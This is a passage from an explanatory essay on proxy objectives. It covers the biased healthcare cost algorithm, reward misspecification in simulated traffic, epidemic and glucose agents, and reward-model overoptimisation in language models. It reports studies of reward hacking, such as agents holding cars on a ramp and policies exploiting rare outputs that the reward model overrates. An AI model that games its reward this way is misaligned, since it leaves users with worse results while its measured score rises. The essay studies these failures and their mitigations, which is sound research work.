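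For total cost, the difference was 0.47 on a base-2 logarithmic scale, so one group needed about 39 per cent more data than the other. For chronic conditions, the difference was not statistically significant. This agrees with the 2019 result, but the method measures how similar the selected groups are, not how sick they are, so a target could pass the test and still be a poor measure of need.

### Is the number of chronic conditions the right target?

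Recorded chronic conditions are also a proxy for medical need, because a condition enters the records only if the patient sees a doctor who diagnoses it. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* warns that clinicians' judgement, unequal access and limited resources can affect recorded diagnoses. If Black patients get less care at the same level of illness, their records probably leave out more of their conditions.

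In that case, the 2019 study understated the difference in illness, so the objection strengthens its main finding. The laboratory results also support the finding, since a high blood sugar reading doesn't depend on whether a doctor recorded a diagnosis of diabetes, although it does depend on someone ordering the test. But the objection weakens the remedy, because a model trained on incomplete records would still underestimate Black patients' need, and an audit against the same records would miss the error, as Modenesi and colleagues acknowledge.

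A different objection is that the sickest patients may not be those who benefit most. Suppose the programme would prevent one hospital stay for every ten patients with six conditions, but three for every ten patients with four conditions. A health system that wants to prevent hospital stays should then prefer the less sick patients.

The 2019 study accepts that benefit would be the ideal criterion. Estimating benefit requires evidence about what happens to similar patients with and without the programme, which is much harder to get than a count of diagnoses. Developers therefore usually assume that patients with the greatest need will benefit most. None of the studies described here measured whether the programme helped Black and white patients equally, so it is well established that Black patients lost places, but not that their health suffered as a result.

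Avoidable cost is a partial answer to this objection, because better care can prevent some emergency visits and hospital stays. The model trained on it selected 21.0 per cent Black patients, compared with 14.1 per cent for the total-cost model. Avoidable cost is also a better target for a health system that mainly wants to save money. A programme can't save money on care that patients will need anyway, and the total-cost model found 13 per cent less avoidable cost than the avoidable-cost model.

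### The manufacturer's test and the regulators' response

The researchers took their findings to the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data on more than 3.5 million patients and confirmed the bias. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a new target that combined predicted cost with predicted health. This reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

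The figure is also 84 per cent in *Dissecting Algorithmic Bias*, a summary of a talk by Obermeyer published by NCQA, an American organisation that assesses the quality of health plans. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* gives 86 per cent, which doesn't match the counts. Both figures describe a test on the manufacturer's data and do not measure how many health systems adopted the new version or how many more Black patients got a place.

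*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that the algorithm had broken no specific rule. Soon after the study appeared, New York's financial and health regulators asked UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum made the algorithm, to show that the algorithm did not discriminate. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule on tools that support decisions about patient care. It requires providers that receive federal health funding to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or certain other traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The duty to identify tools depends on their inputs, but the fault in the 2019 algorithm was in its target.

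An article from the think tank Brookings proposes that regulators ask instead whether an algorithm predicts its ideal target accurately and equitably. They could check this without seeing how the algorithm works, so companies could keep their methods secret. Regulators would still need a measure of the ideal target to compare with the algorithm's scores. The 2019 researchers could make that comparison because the hospital's data included diagnoses and laboratory results as well as costs.

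## Simulated traffic and other hand-written rewards

In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an agent makes a long series of decisions, and each decision affects the situation it faces next. The health system, by contrast, ranked its patients by a prediction, and giving one patient a place did not change how ill the next one was. At every step the agent observes the current *state*, takes an action and receives a number, the *reward*. By trial and error it adjusts its *policy*, the rule that picks an action in each state, to collect as much reward as possible over time. A developer usually writes the reward by hand or trains a model to supply it. The reward is a proxy whenever it differs from what the developer wants.

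### Nine proxies in four simulations

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested what happens to the true reward as agents become more capable. Skalse, Howe and colleagues call it the first peer-reviewed work they know of that focuses on reward hacking (*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, 2022). Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxies for four simulations, trained agents on each proxy and scored them on the true reward. To vary capability, they mainly changed the size of the agent's neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

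| Simulation | True objective | Proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes, gentle acceleration | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| | | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| | | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| | | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Low economic, health and political costs | Penalises health costs too little | No | No |
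| | | Ignores political costs | Yes | Yes |
| Atari game | Points, with smooth movement | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| | | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Low cost of treatment | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

Larger networks often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of the five harmful cases, the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour at a certain size, so results from smaller networks were of little use in predicting the switch. The networks were tiny by current standards, and the sizes at which they switched can't be used to predict where a modern system might do so.

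Increasing other kinds of capability had similar effects. When the traffic agent could control acceleration more finely, its proxy reward stayed about the same but its true reward fell. Pan and colleagues count neither Atari proxy as harmful, but with longer training on the one that underweights smooth movement, both rewards rose at first and then the true reward fell.

In the glucose case, larger networks gave more insulin and reduced the risk of a dangerous fall in blood sugar. At the study's prices of $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, the extra insulin cost more than the avoided visits saved. This policy works well for patients who can easily afford the insulin, but may not for those who struggle to pay. Of the nine cases, this is the closest to a proxy that fails an identifiable subgroup, but Pan and colleagues simulated the treatment and did not compare groups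 of patients.

### Cars held on the ramp

In the merging simulation, a ramp joins a motorway. A standard model of human driving controls most of the cars, and the agent controls the acceleration of a few self-driving ones. The agent observes the position and speed of each self-driving car and of the cars directly in front of and behind it. The true reward is higher when the average commute is shorter and acceleration is gentler. The proxy replaces commute time with average speed.

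Agents with small networks merged onto the motorway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because the motorway cars greatly outnumbered the ramp cars and no longer had to slow down for them. But the average commute became much longer, because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

An invented example shows how both averages can rise. Suppose 18 cars on the motorway and 2 on the ramp each have to travel 3,000 metres, and the ramp cars take 900 seconds in all if held.

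| | Ramp cars merge | Ramp cars held |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of motorway cars | 20 m/s | 25 m/s |
| Speed of ramp cars | 15 m/s | 0 m/s while held |
| Average speed | 19.5 m/s | 22.5 m/s |
| Journey time of motorway cars | 150 s | 120 s |
| Journey time of ramp cars | 200 s | 900 s |
| Average journey time | 155 s | 198 s |

A car's speed can't fall below zero, so stopping two cars out of 20 can lower the average speed only a little, even though their journey times can grow without limit.

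In the simulation, the total true reward fell sharply along with the ramp passengers' share of it, so the failure wasn't limited to a subgroup. A city that tracked the average commute would have noticed it without separating drivers into groups. Pan and colleagues show the proxy and true rewards only in plots and give no results by group, so readers can't calculate the ramp passengers' loss.

Measuring commute time correctly would not fully protect the ramp passengers either. If the held cars in the example took 400 seconds instead of 900, the average journey would fall to 148 seconds, and a planner who wanted the lowest average would hold them even though this doubled their journey time. The cars compete for road space, as the oak and pine logs competed for saw time.

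The proxy that measures speed only near the merge can hide a group's loss in a different way. Pan and colleagues give the example of a city that monitors only its motorways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. The people who lose are outside the measured area, so no breakdown of the city's data would reveal them.

### Positive correlation and hidden failures

Pan and colleagues also checked whether hacking happened only when the proxy was obviously poor. They calculated the correlation between proxy and true rewards over 30 runs of a policy, first early in training and again when its proxy reward was highest. The correlation was positive in most cases, but hacking still occurred. The correlation was lower after training but still high.

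The merging case is an exception, the only one tested with a negative correlation. Pairs with a negative correlation showed the most hacking, and pairs with a very high correlation showed none. Correlation is therefore informative, but a positive correlation does not rule out hacking. The correlation also compares runs of one policy, whereas training chooses between policies. The correlation between volume and value in the log example had a similar weakness.

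A developer who can't observe the true reward might look for unusual behaviour instead. Pan and colleagues tested three detectors that compare a policy's actions with those of a small, trusted policy. Random guessing would give an AUC of 50 per cent, and each detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one of five tasks.

### How a small error spreads

An agent's actions affect which states come next, unlike a mill's cuts, which don't affect the next log. A policy can therefore make a rare state common. Suppose a proxy is exact except in one state, where it overestimates the reward by 10, and ordinary behaviour reaches that state once in 1,000 steps. The average error is then 0.01 per step. If the agent instead enters that state and stays there, the average error approaches 10 per step.

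The 2ε bound still holds for the average reward per step, but ε must be at least as large as the largest error in any state a policy could reach. Testing the proxy on ordinary behaviour can't establish that ε is large enough.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states. In the common state, the agent receives a reward of 0 and has a 1 in 15 chance of reaching the intermediate state each time it tries to leave. The intermediate state has a reward of −1, and from there the agent can stay or move to the goal. The goal has a reward of 20 and leads back to the common state.

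The best policy is to always try to move. A full cycle takes 17 steps on average and yields a reward of 20 − 1 = 19, or 1.12 per step. Suppose the proxy gives a reward of 1.5 in the intermediate state, perhaps because a developer wanted to encourage progress, and is correct elsewhere.

| Policy | Proxy reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| Stay in the intermediate state | 1.50 | −1.00 |

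The policy that maximises the proxy stays in the intermediate state, and no policy has a lower true reward. Yet the correlation between the two rewards is 0.99 under the policy that always moves, because the agent then spends only one step in 17 in the state where they differ.

With these numbers, the agent gets stuck if the proxy reward in the intermediate state is more than 1.25. Marklund and colleagues describe the trap with a proxy reward one-twentieth the size of the goal's reward. Here that would be 1, which is too small to trap the agent. A proxy reward of one-twentieth traps the agent only if the chance of leaving the common state is below 1 in 19.

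Their theorem concerns proxies that mix a state's reward with its *value*, which is the reward an optimal agent can expect from that state onwards, relative to the average. The intermediate state has a low reward but a high value because it leads to the goal. The agent gets stuck with any fixed share of value in the proxy, however small, if the goal's reward is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough. In the example, a share of about 13 per cent is sufficient. Rewards learned from people's choices can contain such a mixture, because people choose partly by what they expect to happen later.

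Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to arise when an agent can't often revisit high-reward states but can easily remain in a state that is useful only as a step towards them. They prove the result only for the three-state example.

### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy *hackable* if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. An unhackable proxy is safe to optimise by any method, because raising the proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

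They illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot cleans each room completely or not at all.

If the robot can also act at random, that second proxy becomes hackable too. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, while cleaning the attic with 10 per cent probability earns 0.1 on both.

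Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Suppose one policy is best on both rewards, another is worst on both, and the agent can follow the best one with some probability and the worst one otherwise. Any other policy then has the same true reward as some blend of the two, say 60 per cent best, and the same proxy reward as a possibly different blend, say 40 per cent best. A 50 per cent blend has a higher proxy reward than that policy but a lower true reward, so the proxy is hackable. The proxy is unhackable only if the two percentages match for every policy, which means that both rewards rank all policies identically.

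The theorem also covers agents whose policy must be fixed in advance and can't blend in this way. If all such policies are available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. This still holds if we consider only policies that come close to the highest proxy reward. But if the set of policies is finite, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

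Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts policies that training would be very unlikely to find, and it treats a negligible misranking the same as a disastrous one. The parcel-locker policy that accepts every parcel would fail such a test, even though it costs almost the same as the best policy. Skalse and colleagues suggest a looser version that counts only pairs of policies whose true rewards differ by more than a threshold.

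### A geometric account and a stopping rule

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses geometry to explain why the true reward can rise at first and then fall. The paper represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Each reward function corresponds to a direction, and a policy's expected reward depends on how far its point lies in that direction.

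Training on the proxy moves the point roughly in the proxy's direction. While the point is inside the solid, the true reward also rises if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees. When the point reaches a face, it can't go further in the same direction and has to slide along the face. The new direction may lead away from the true reward, even though the proxy is still rising. After each later turn, the proxy rises less over the same distance, and the true reward becomes more likely to fall.

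This suggests when to stop. Suppose the developer knows that the true reward's direction is at most θ degrees from the proxy's, and training is moving at an angle of φ to the proxy. In the worst case, the angle between the movement and the true reward is φ + θ. The true reward can fall once this exceeds 90 degrees, which is the same as

cos φ < sin θ.

The left-hand side is how fast the proxy is rising, as a fraction of its fastest possible rate. If θ is 30 degrees, training should stop when that fraction is below one half.

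Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small artificial problems, including grids, trees and randomly generated environments. Without the rule, the true reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but stopping early lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule stops optimisation as soon as any possible true reward could fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising.

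The rule also needs a reliable value for θ. If the real angle is larger than the value used, the result may be as bad as with no rule. Because θ describes the total reward, the rule does not protect a group whose share falls while the total rises.

### Planning for the worst possible reward

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) assumes that the developer has a *reference policy* with acceptable behaviour, and that the proxy and the true reward have a known correlation, r, in the situations this policy encounters. Many rewards could have that correlation with the proxy. The paper's method, Max-Min, looks for the policy with the highest worst-case performance across these rewards.

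They derive a formula for that worst case. First rescale the proxy so that it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. If P is a new policy's average proxy reward on this scale, its worst-case gain over the reference policy is

rP − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²).

Here χ² measures how much the new policy changes the frequency of each state and action. You calculate it by squaring each new frequency, dividing by the old one, adding up the results and subtracting 1.

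The formula would have predicted the loss in the three-state example. Suppose the reference policy always moves, and χ² is computed over states alone because the rewards don't depend on the action. Staying in the intermediate state raises that state's frequency from 1 in 17 to 1, so χ² is 17 − 1 = 16. With r at 0.992 and P at 0.05, the worst-case gain is −0.45 standard deviations of the true reward, or −2.12 per step, which is exactly the true loss. Keeping the reference policy scores 0, so Max-Min would not select the policy that stays.

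Liu and colleagues tested the method on the traffic merge, epidemic and glucose simulations, a grid where an agent waters tomatoes, and a language model trained with a learned reward. In the glucose simulation they swapped the roles, making cost the proxy and health risk the true objective. They compared Max-Min with ORPO, an earlier method by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan that optimises the proxy but penalises departures from the reference policy. Higher figures are better throughout, and the worst-case figures are in standard deviations.

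| Simulation | True reward: reference | True reward: ORPO | True reward: Max-Min | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Epidemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

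Max-Min had the better worst case in all five environments. It also had the higher true reward in the epidemic and glucose simulations. In the other three, its improvement over the reference policy was smaller than ORPO's, by 25 per cent in traffic, 27 per cent with tomatoes and 35 per cent with the language model. These gaps may be overstated, because ORPO's setting was chosen to give the highest true reward, which a developer who can't observe the true reward couldn't do.

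In the traffic simulation, Max-Min had a slightly higher proxy reward than ORPO (1,547 against 1,543) but a lower true reward. A variant that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features had a true reward of −675, close to ORPO's. Its worst case was −11,900, so it lost most of the worst-case protection.

The worst-case figures are less reassuring than they look beside ORPO's, because every Max-Min policy in the table scores below 0, which is the reference policy's score by definition. The formula therefore guaranteed none of the improvements in true reward. Training also failed to find the best policy by its own criterion, since keeping the reference policy would have scored higher.

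The results also depend heavily on r, which a developer would have to guess. In the traffic simulation, Max-Min beat the reference policy when Liu and colleagues set r to 0.3 or 0.4. At 0.1, 0.2 and every setting from 0.5 to 0.8, it did worse than the reference, with a true reward as low as −1,428.

The "worst case" in this method is the least favourable reward function, not the outcome for the worst-off drivers. The true reward in the traffic simulation still depends on the average commute. Liu and colleagues report no separate results for cars on the ramp, so readers can't tell whether the drivers who lost most under the original proxy did any better.

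## Learned reward models under growing optimisation

Pan and colleagues could write a formula for a short commute, but nobody can write one for a helpful answer. Developers of language models therefore collect people's choices between answers, fit a reward model to those choices and train the language model to increase the reward model's score. The proxy's errors come from whatever the reward model failed to learn, so a developer can't find them by reading a formula.

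### Fitting the reward model

A rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The usual method, the *Bradley–Terry model*, assumes that the chance of picking response A over response B depends on the difference between their rewards, r(A) and r(B):

Pr(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A lead of 1 point means raters prefer A 73 per cent of the time, and a lead of 2 points means 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible.

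Adding 5 points to the score of every response to one prompt would not change any of these probabilities, so the scores have no natural zero.

### Two ways to optimise the score

In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes n responses to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. The language model doesn't change, and n measures the optimisation pressure.

The alternative is to train the language model by reinforcement learning, usually with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty depends on the *KL divergence*, which is the average, over the new model's responses, of the logarithm of each response's new probability divided by its old one. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Training then tries to maximise

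average score − λ × KL divergence.

If the model could take any form, the best solution would multiply each response's original probability by e^(score/λ) and rescale the results to add up to 1. A smaller λ means stronger optimisation.

Researchers usually compare the two methods by their divergence. Best-of-n has a divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.2 nats for 8 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000.

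### An example with five outputs

The numerical model in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* is small enough to calculate by hand. A language model can give five outputs to one prompt:

| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
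| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A ranks a, b and c correctly but overrates d and e, which are rare. Best-of-n returns output c if all n samples score no higher than c on the proxy and at least one is c. The probability of this is 0.96ⁿ − 0.80ⁿ, because 96 per cent of samples score no higher than c and 80 per cent score lower. The same reasoning gives the other probabilities.

| n | Returns c | Returns d | Returns e | Average proxy A | Average true reward |
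|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 3.5% | 0.5% | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 55% | 24% | 4% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 64 | 7% | 65% | 27% | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| 1,024 | 0% | 0.6% | 99.4% | 1.00 | 0.10 |

With 8 samples, optimisation mainly replaces a and b with c, so the true reward rises to its peak. With 64, the samples usually include d or e, and the proxy scores both higher than c.

Proxy B overrates a, the most common output. The true reward falls to 0.18 with 2 samples and to 0.05 with 4. The divergence from the starting model is only 0.7 nats for always returning a, compared with 5.3 nats for always returning e. A limit of 1 nat would therefore prevent the worst outcome under proxy A but not under proxy B.

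### The curves measured in 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in language models. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. Its score, the *gold reward*, was the true objective in the experiment. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the response with the higher gold reward as the preferred one. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 per cent of these labels and kept the rest for testing.

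The gold reward rose at first and later fell as they optimised against a proxy. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the change in average gold reward:

- Best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β the later decline. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results with up to 60,000.

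Larger proxies had a smaller β, which means the gold reward declined more slowly. More preference data also raised the gold reward, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not raise the gold reward at a given divergence. Its effect was like stopping the training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

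They connect α with regressional Goodhart and β with extremal Goodhart. If the proxy's errors were independent normal noise, the gold reward would rise more slowly than the proxy but never fall. The fall must therefore have another cause, such as responses unlike those in the training data. For instance, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

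A later study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), examined methods that train the language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted the results of these methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the true objective. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

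### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. If a developer has M comparisons and allows a divergence of K, the average gain in true reward is at most

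σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM)).

The limit from K applies because a model that stays close to its starting point can't concentrate much on the best responses. The limit from M applies because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the data contain no information about responses outside those comparisons. The best of m draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean, which gives the formula, apart from the added 1.

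If p is 1 per cent and M is 300,000, the data cover about 6,000 responses that suit the prompt. The gain then can't exceed 4.17σ, even if we allow more than 8.7 nats of divergence. Doubling the data raises this limit only to 4.33σ.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable choice of comparisons can achieve a gain of the same order. But the proxy in that proof is the best possible estimate given the comparisons, so its average score always equals the average true reward. With such a proxy, the true reward levels off and never falls. The model therefore explains the ceiling on the gain but not the decline that Gao and colleagues measured.

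To test the formula, they used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they found the n with the highest average gold reward. These peaks fell close to a straight line when plotted against √(log M), with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy, where 1 is a perfect fit.

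The evidence for an exact √(log M) shape is weaker than it looks from the R². A line in log M fitted the smallest proxy almost as well (R² = 0.990), and slightly better when the labels contained random errors. With error-free labels, statistical tests favoured √(log M) for the two larger proxies but not for the smallest.

Aouad and colleagues also increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset had 2 prompts and the largest had 1,000. The curve therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit came from more comparisons and how much from more varied prompts. Variety may matter a great deal, because a real reward model has to judge responses it has never seen. That is impossible in the theory, where rewards are independent.

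### The exact gain on each prompt

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive the gain from the best solution to the penalised problem without assuming a normal distribution. In that solution, the score of a response equals λ times the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, plus a constant for the prompt. Averaging the score over the new model's responses, then over the old model's, and subtracting gives

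gain = λ × (KL from old to new + KL from new to old).

They say this disproves the older belief that the gain grows with the square root of the divergence. The two results agree when scores are normally distributed, but can differ for other distributions. In the normal case, the gain is σ²/λ and each divergence K is σ²/(2λ²), so the gain equals σ√(2K), the same as the first limit in Aouad and colleagues' formula.

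In experiments on safety and summarisation, best-of-n came close to the theoretical limit, while two common reinforcement learning methods fell well short. Gao and colleagues had also found that reinforcement learning needs more divergence than best-of-n for the same effect.

A second formula covers the case where the developer optimises a proxy but cares about the gold reward. Each response from the starting model has a weight, which is e^(proxy score/λ) divided by the average of e^(proxy score/λ) over the model's responses to the same prompt. The change in gold reward on that prompt is the covariance between gold reward and weight. The change is negative if the responses with the largest weights tend to have low gold rewards. A developer can estimate this change from samples of the starting model, before any training.

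Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the gap between optimising the proxy and optimising the gold reward grows as the proxy's errors get larger or λ gets smaller. They also prove that, under their assumptions, averaging several reward models reduces the problem. Averaging only removes errors that differ between models, so an error that all of them learned from the same raters remains.

### Rare outputs with very large errors

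A small divergence can still have a large effect on the proxy. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy as the true reward plus an error and ask how often very large errors occur. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential function as the value grows.

Suppose one response in a million from the starting model is worthless but has a proxy error of 1,000. A policy that gives such responses 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise behaves like the starting model, raises the average proxy score by 10 at a divergence of only 0.08 nats. If one response in a trillion also has an error of a million, a policy can get the same rise by giving that response once in 100,000 times, at a divergence of 0.00015 nats.

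Kwa and colleagues prove that heavy-tailed errors allow policies to reach an arbitrarily high proxy score while diverging as little as desired from the starting model. If the true reward is not itself heavy-tailed, these policies do no better on it than the starting model. With light-tailed errors, raising the proxy score this way requires a larger divergence. If an error of 1,000 had a probability of e^−1000 under the starting model, a policy that gave such responses 1 per cent of the time would have a divergence of 9.9 nats.

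The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Some other policies with very high penalised scores have a high true reward. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then reducing the penalty raises the true reward without limit. They concede that the errors are probably not independent of the true reward in practice.

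Their tests of two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, mostly suggested light tails. The 7-billion model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model were roughly normal, though its scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1 per cent of the time would cost about 13 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. (They print 0.026, but their own figures give 0.019.)

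This is fairly good evidence that the two models were safe from the extreme failure, but the tests measured the scores and not the errors, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings. A bounded reward would rule the failure out.

The divergence limit is usually an average over prompts, so it also doesn't determine which prompts get worse responses. Instead of giving the worthless response to 1 per cent of all requests, a policy could give it every time on one kind of prompt that makes up 1 per cent of requests. The average proxy score would again rise by 10, and the average divergence would be 0.14 nats. Users who send that kind of prompt would get nothing useful, while other users would notice no change.

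### Is the loss spread evenly over prompts?

The published curves don't show whether optimisation fails for some prompts, because many different patterns across prompts produce the same average. Best-of-n uses the same n for every prompt, so if each prompt follows Gao and colleagues' formula with its own α and β, the average across prompts follows the same formula, with the average α and β.

In this invented example, α is 1 for every prompt. In the first case, β is 0.2 for every prompt. In the second, β is 0.1 for 80 per cent of prompts and 0.6 for the other 20 per cent, which also averages 0.2. The table shows the change in gold reward.

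| n | Average in both cases | Second case: 80% of prompts | Second case: 20% of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 6 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| about 1,400 | 1.25 | 1.88 | −1.25 |
| about 22,000 | 1.20 | 2.10 | −2.40 |

A developer who stopped at the peak of the average would use about 1,400 samples. In the second case, a fifth of the prompts would then get worse answers than with no optimisation. Those prompts do best with about 4 samples.

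The five-output example also shows that the average can improve while some prompts get worse. Suppose the proxy has proxy A's fault on nine prompts in ten and proxy B's fault on the tenth. With 8 samples, the average true reward roughly doubles, from 0.31 to 0.61, but on the tenth prompt it falls from 0.31 to almost zero.

There is some reason to expect uneven losses in practice. Gao and colleagues mention that, in other experiments, optimised models wrote very long answers even when short ones would have been better. Prompts that call for short answers are therefore plausibly a subgroup that loses out, though they give no figures for this. According to the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), the main obstacle in reward modelling is generalisation to unseen prompts, responses and language models. A reward model that generalises badly should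 do worst on prompts unlike those it was trained on.

Aouad and colleagues' formula supports the same conclusion if p varies between kinds of prompt. With 300,000 comparisons, a common kind with a p of 1 per cent can benefit from up to 8.7 nats of divergence, but a rare kind with a p of 0.01 per cent from only up to 4.1. A single limit for all prompts would be too strict for the common kind or too loose for the rare one.

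None of this measures the loss, because Gao and colleagues' curves show averages over prompts, and Aouad and colleagues report gold gains only as averages over their 128 prompts, although they list the prompts' topics. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) comes closest to a breakdown. It tests a method that automatically rewrites an AI research agent's instructions, and plots the change in reward by topic on 500 new tasks. Reward rose on average and for most topics. But this is the reward the method optimised, so a topic where the agent learned to exploit it would look like an improvement.

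The studies show that the average gold reward can rise and then fall. They leave open whether reward models show the timber pattern across prompts, in which the average stays high while an identifiable kind of prompt does badly.

### An experiment that would measure it

The experiment by Aouad and colleagues already has most of what is needed, because it includes gold and proxy scores for 8,192 responses to each prompt. The analysis could run as follows:

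1. Sort the prompts into groups before looking at the results, for instance by topic, by the length of answer they call for, by the starting model's success rate and by how many similar prompts the reward model saw in training.
2. For each prompt and each n, calculate the average gold reward of the response that the proxy picks from n samples.
3. Subtract the average gold reward of a single random response. A negative result means that optimisation made the answers to that prompt worse.
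4. Calculate the regret by comparing the proxy's pick with the response that has the highest gold reward among the same n samples.
5. Report both figures for each group at the n where the overall average peaks, along with the share of prompts that got worse.

The regret in step 4 matters because prompts differ in how much improvement is possible. Aouad and colleagues examined four prompts and found that their gold rewards had differently shaped distributions, so the same n would bring different gains even with a perfect proxy.

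The 128 prompts are too few for a reliable breakdown by subject. They include 43 on coding, 14 on mathematics and 8 on creative writing. If the gain varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1, an average over 8 prompts has a standard error of 0.35. Reducing that to 0.1 would take 100 prompts per group. Finding the worst group and measuring its loss would again require separate sets of prompts.

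People would also have to check a sample of the gold scores in each group. If the gold model and the proxy both overrate long answers, the measured loss on prompts that need short ones will be too small.

Reinforcement learning needs a separate test because best-of-n handles each prompt independently, while training changes one set of parameters for all prompts. Training that improves coding may therefore worsen creative writing. The covariance formula can use the same samples to predict how ideal training would affect each prompt, but it can't predict this interference.

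### When the feedback itself is wrong on some prompts

The working paper *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) offers a theory of concentrated failure. A fixed share α of contexts, which can be read as prompts, is "hard", and raters' feedback on them is biased. (This α is unrelated to the one in Gao and colleagues' formulas.) The paper considers two worlds that differ only in which action is better in the hard contexts. Raters favour the truly better action with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other.

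Gaikwad claims two results. Without help, a learner who collects n labels may still lose an average of at least

(γ/4) × e^(−nακ),

where γ is the average value at stake in the hard contexts and κ depends on ε. This lower limit shrinks towards zero as n grows. With an "oracle" that identifies the hard contexts, the learner can supposedly work out which world it is in by taking a majority vote of the labels there.

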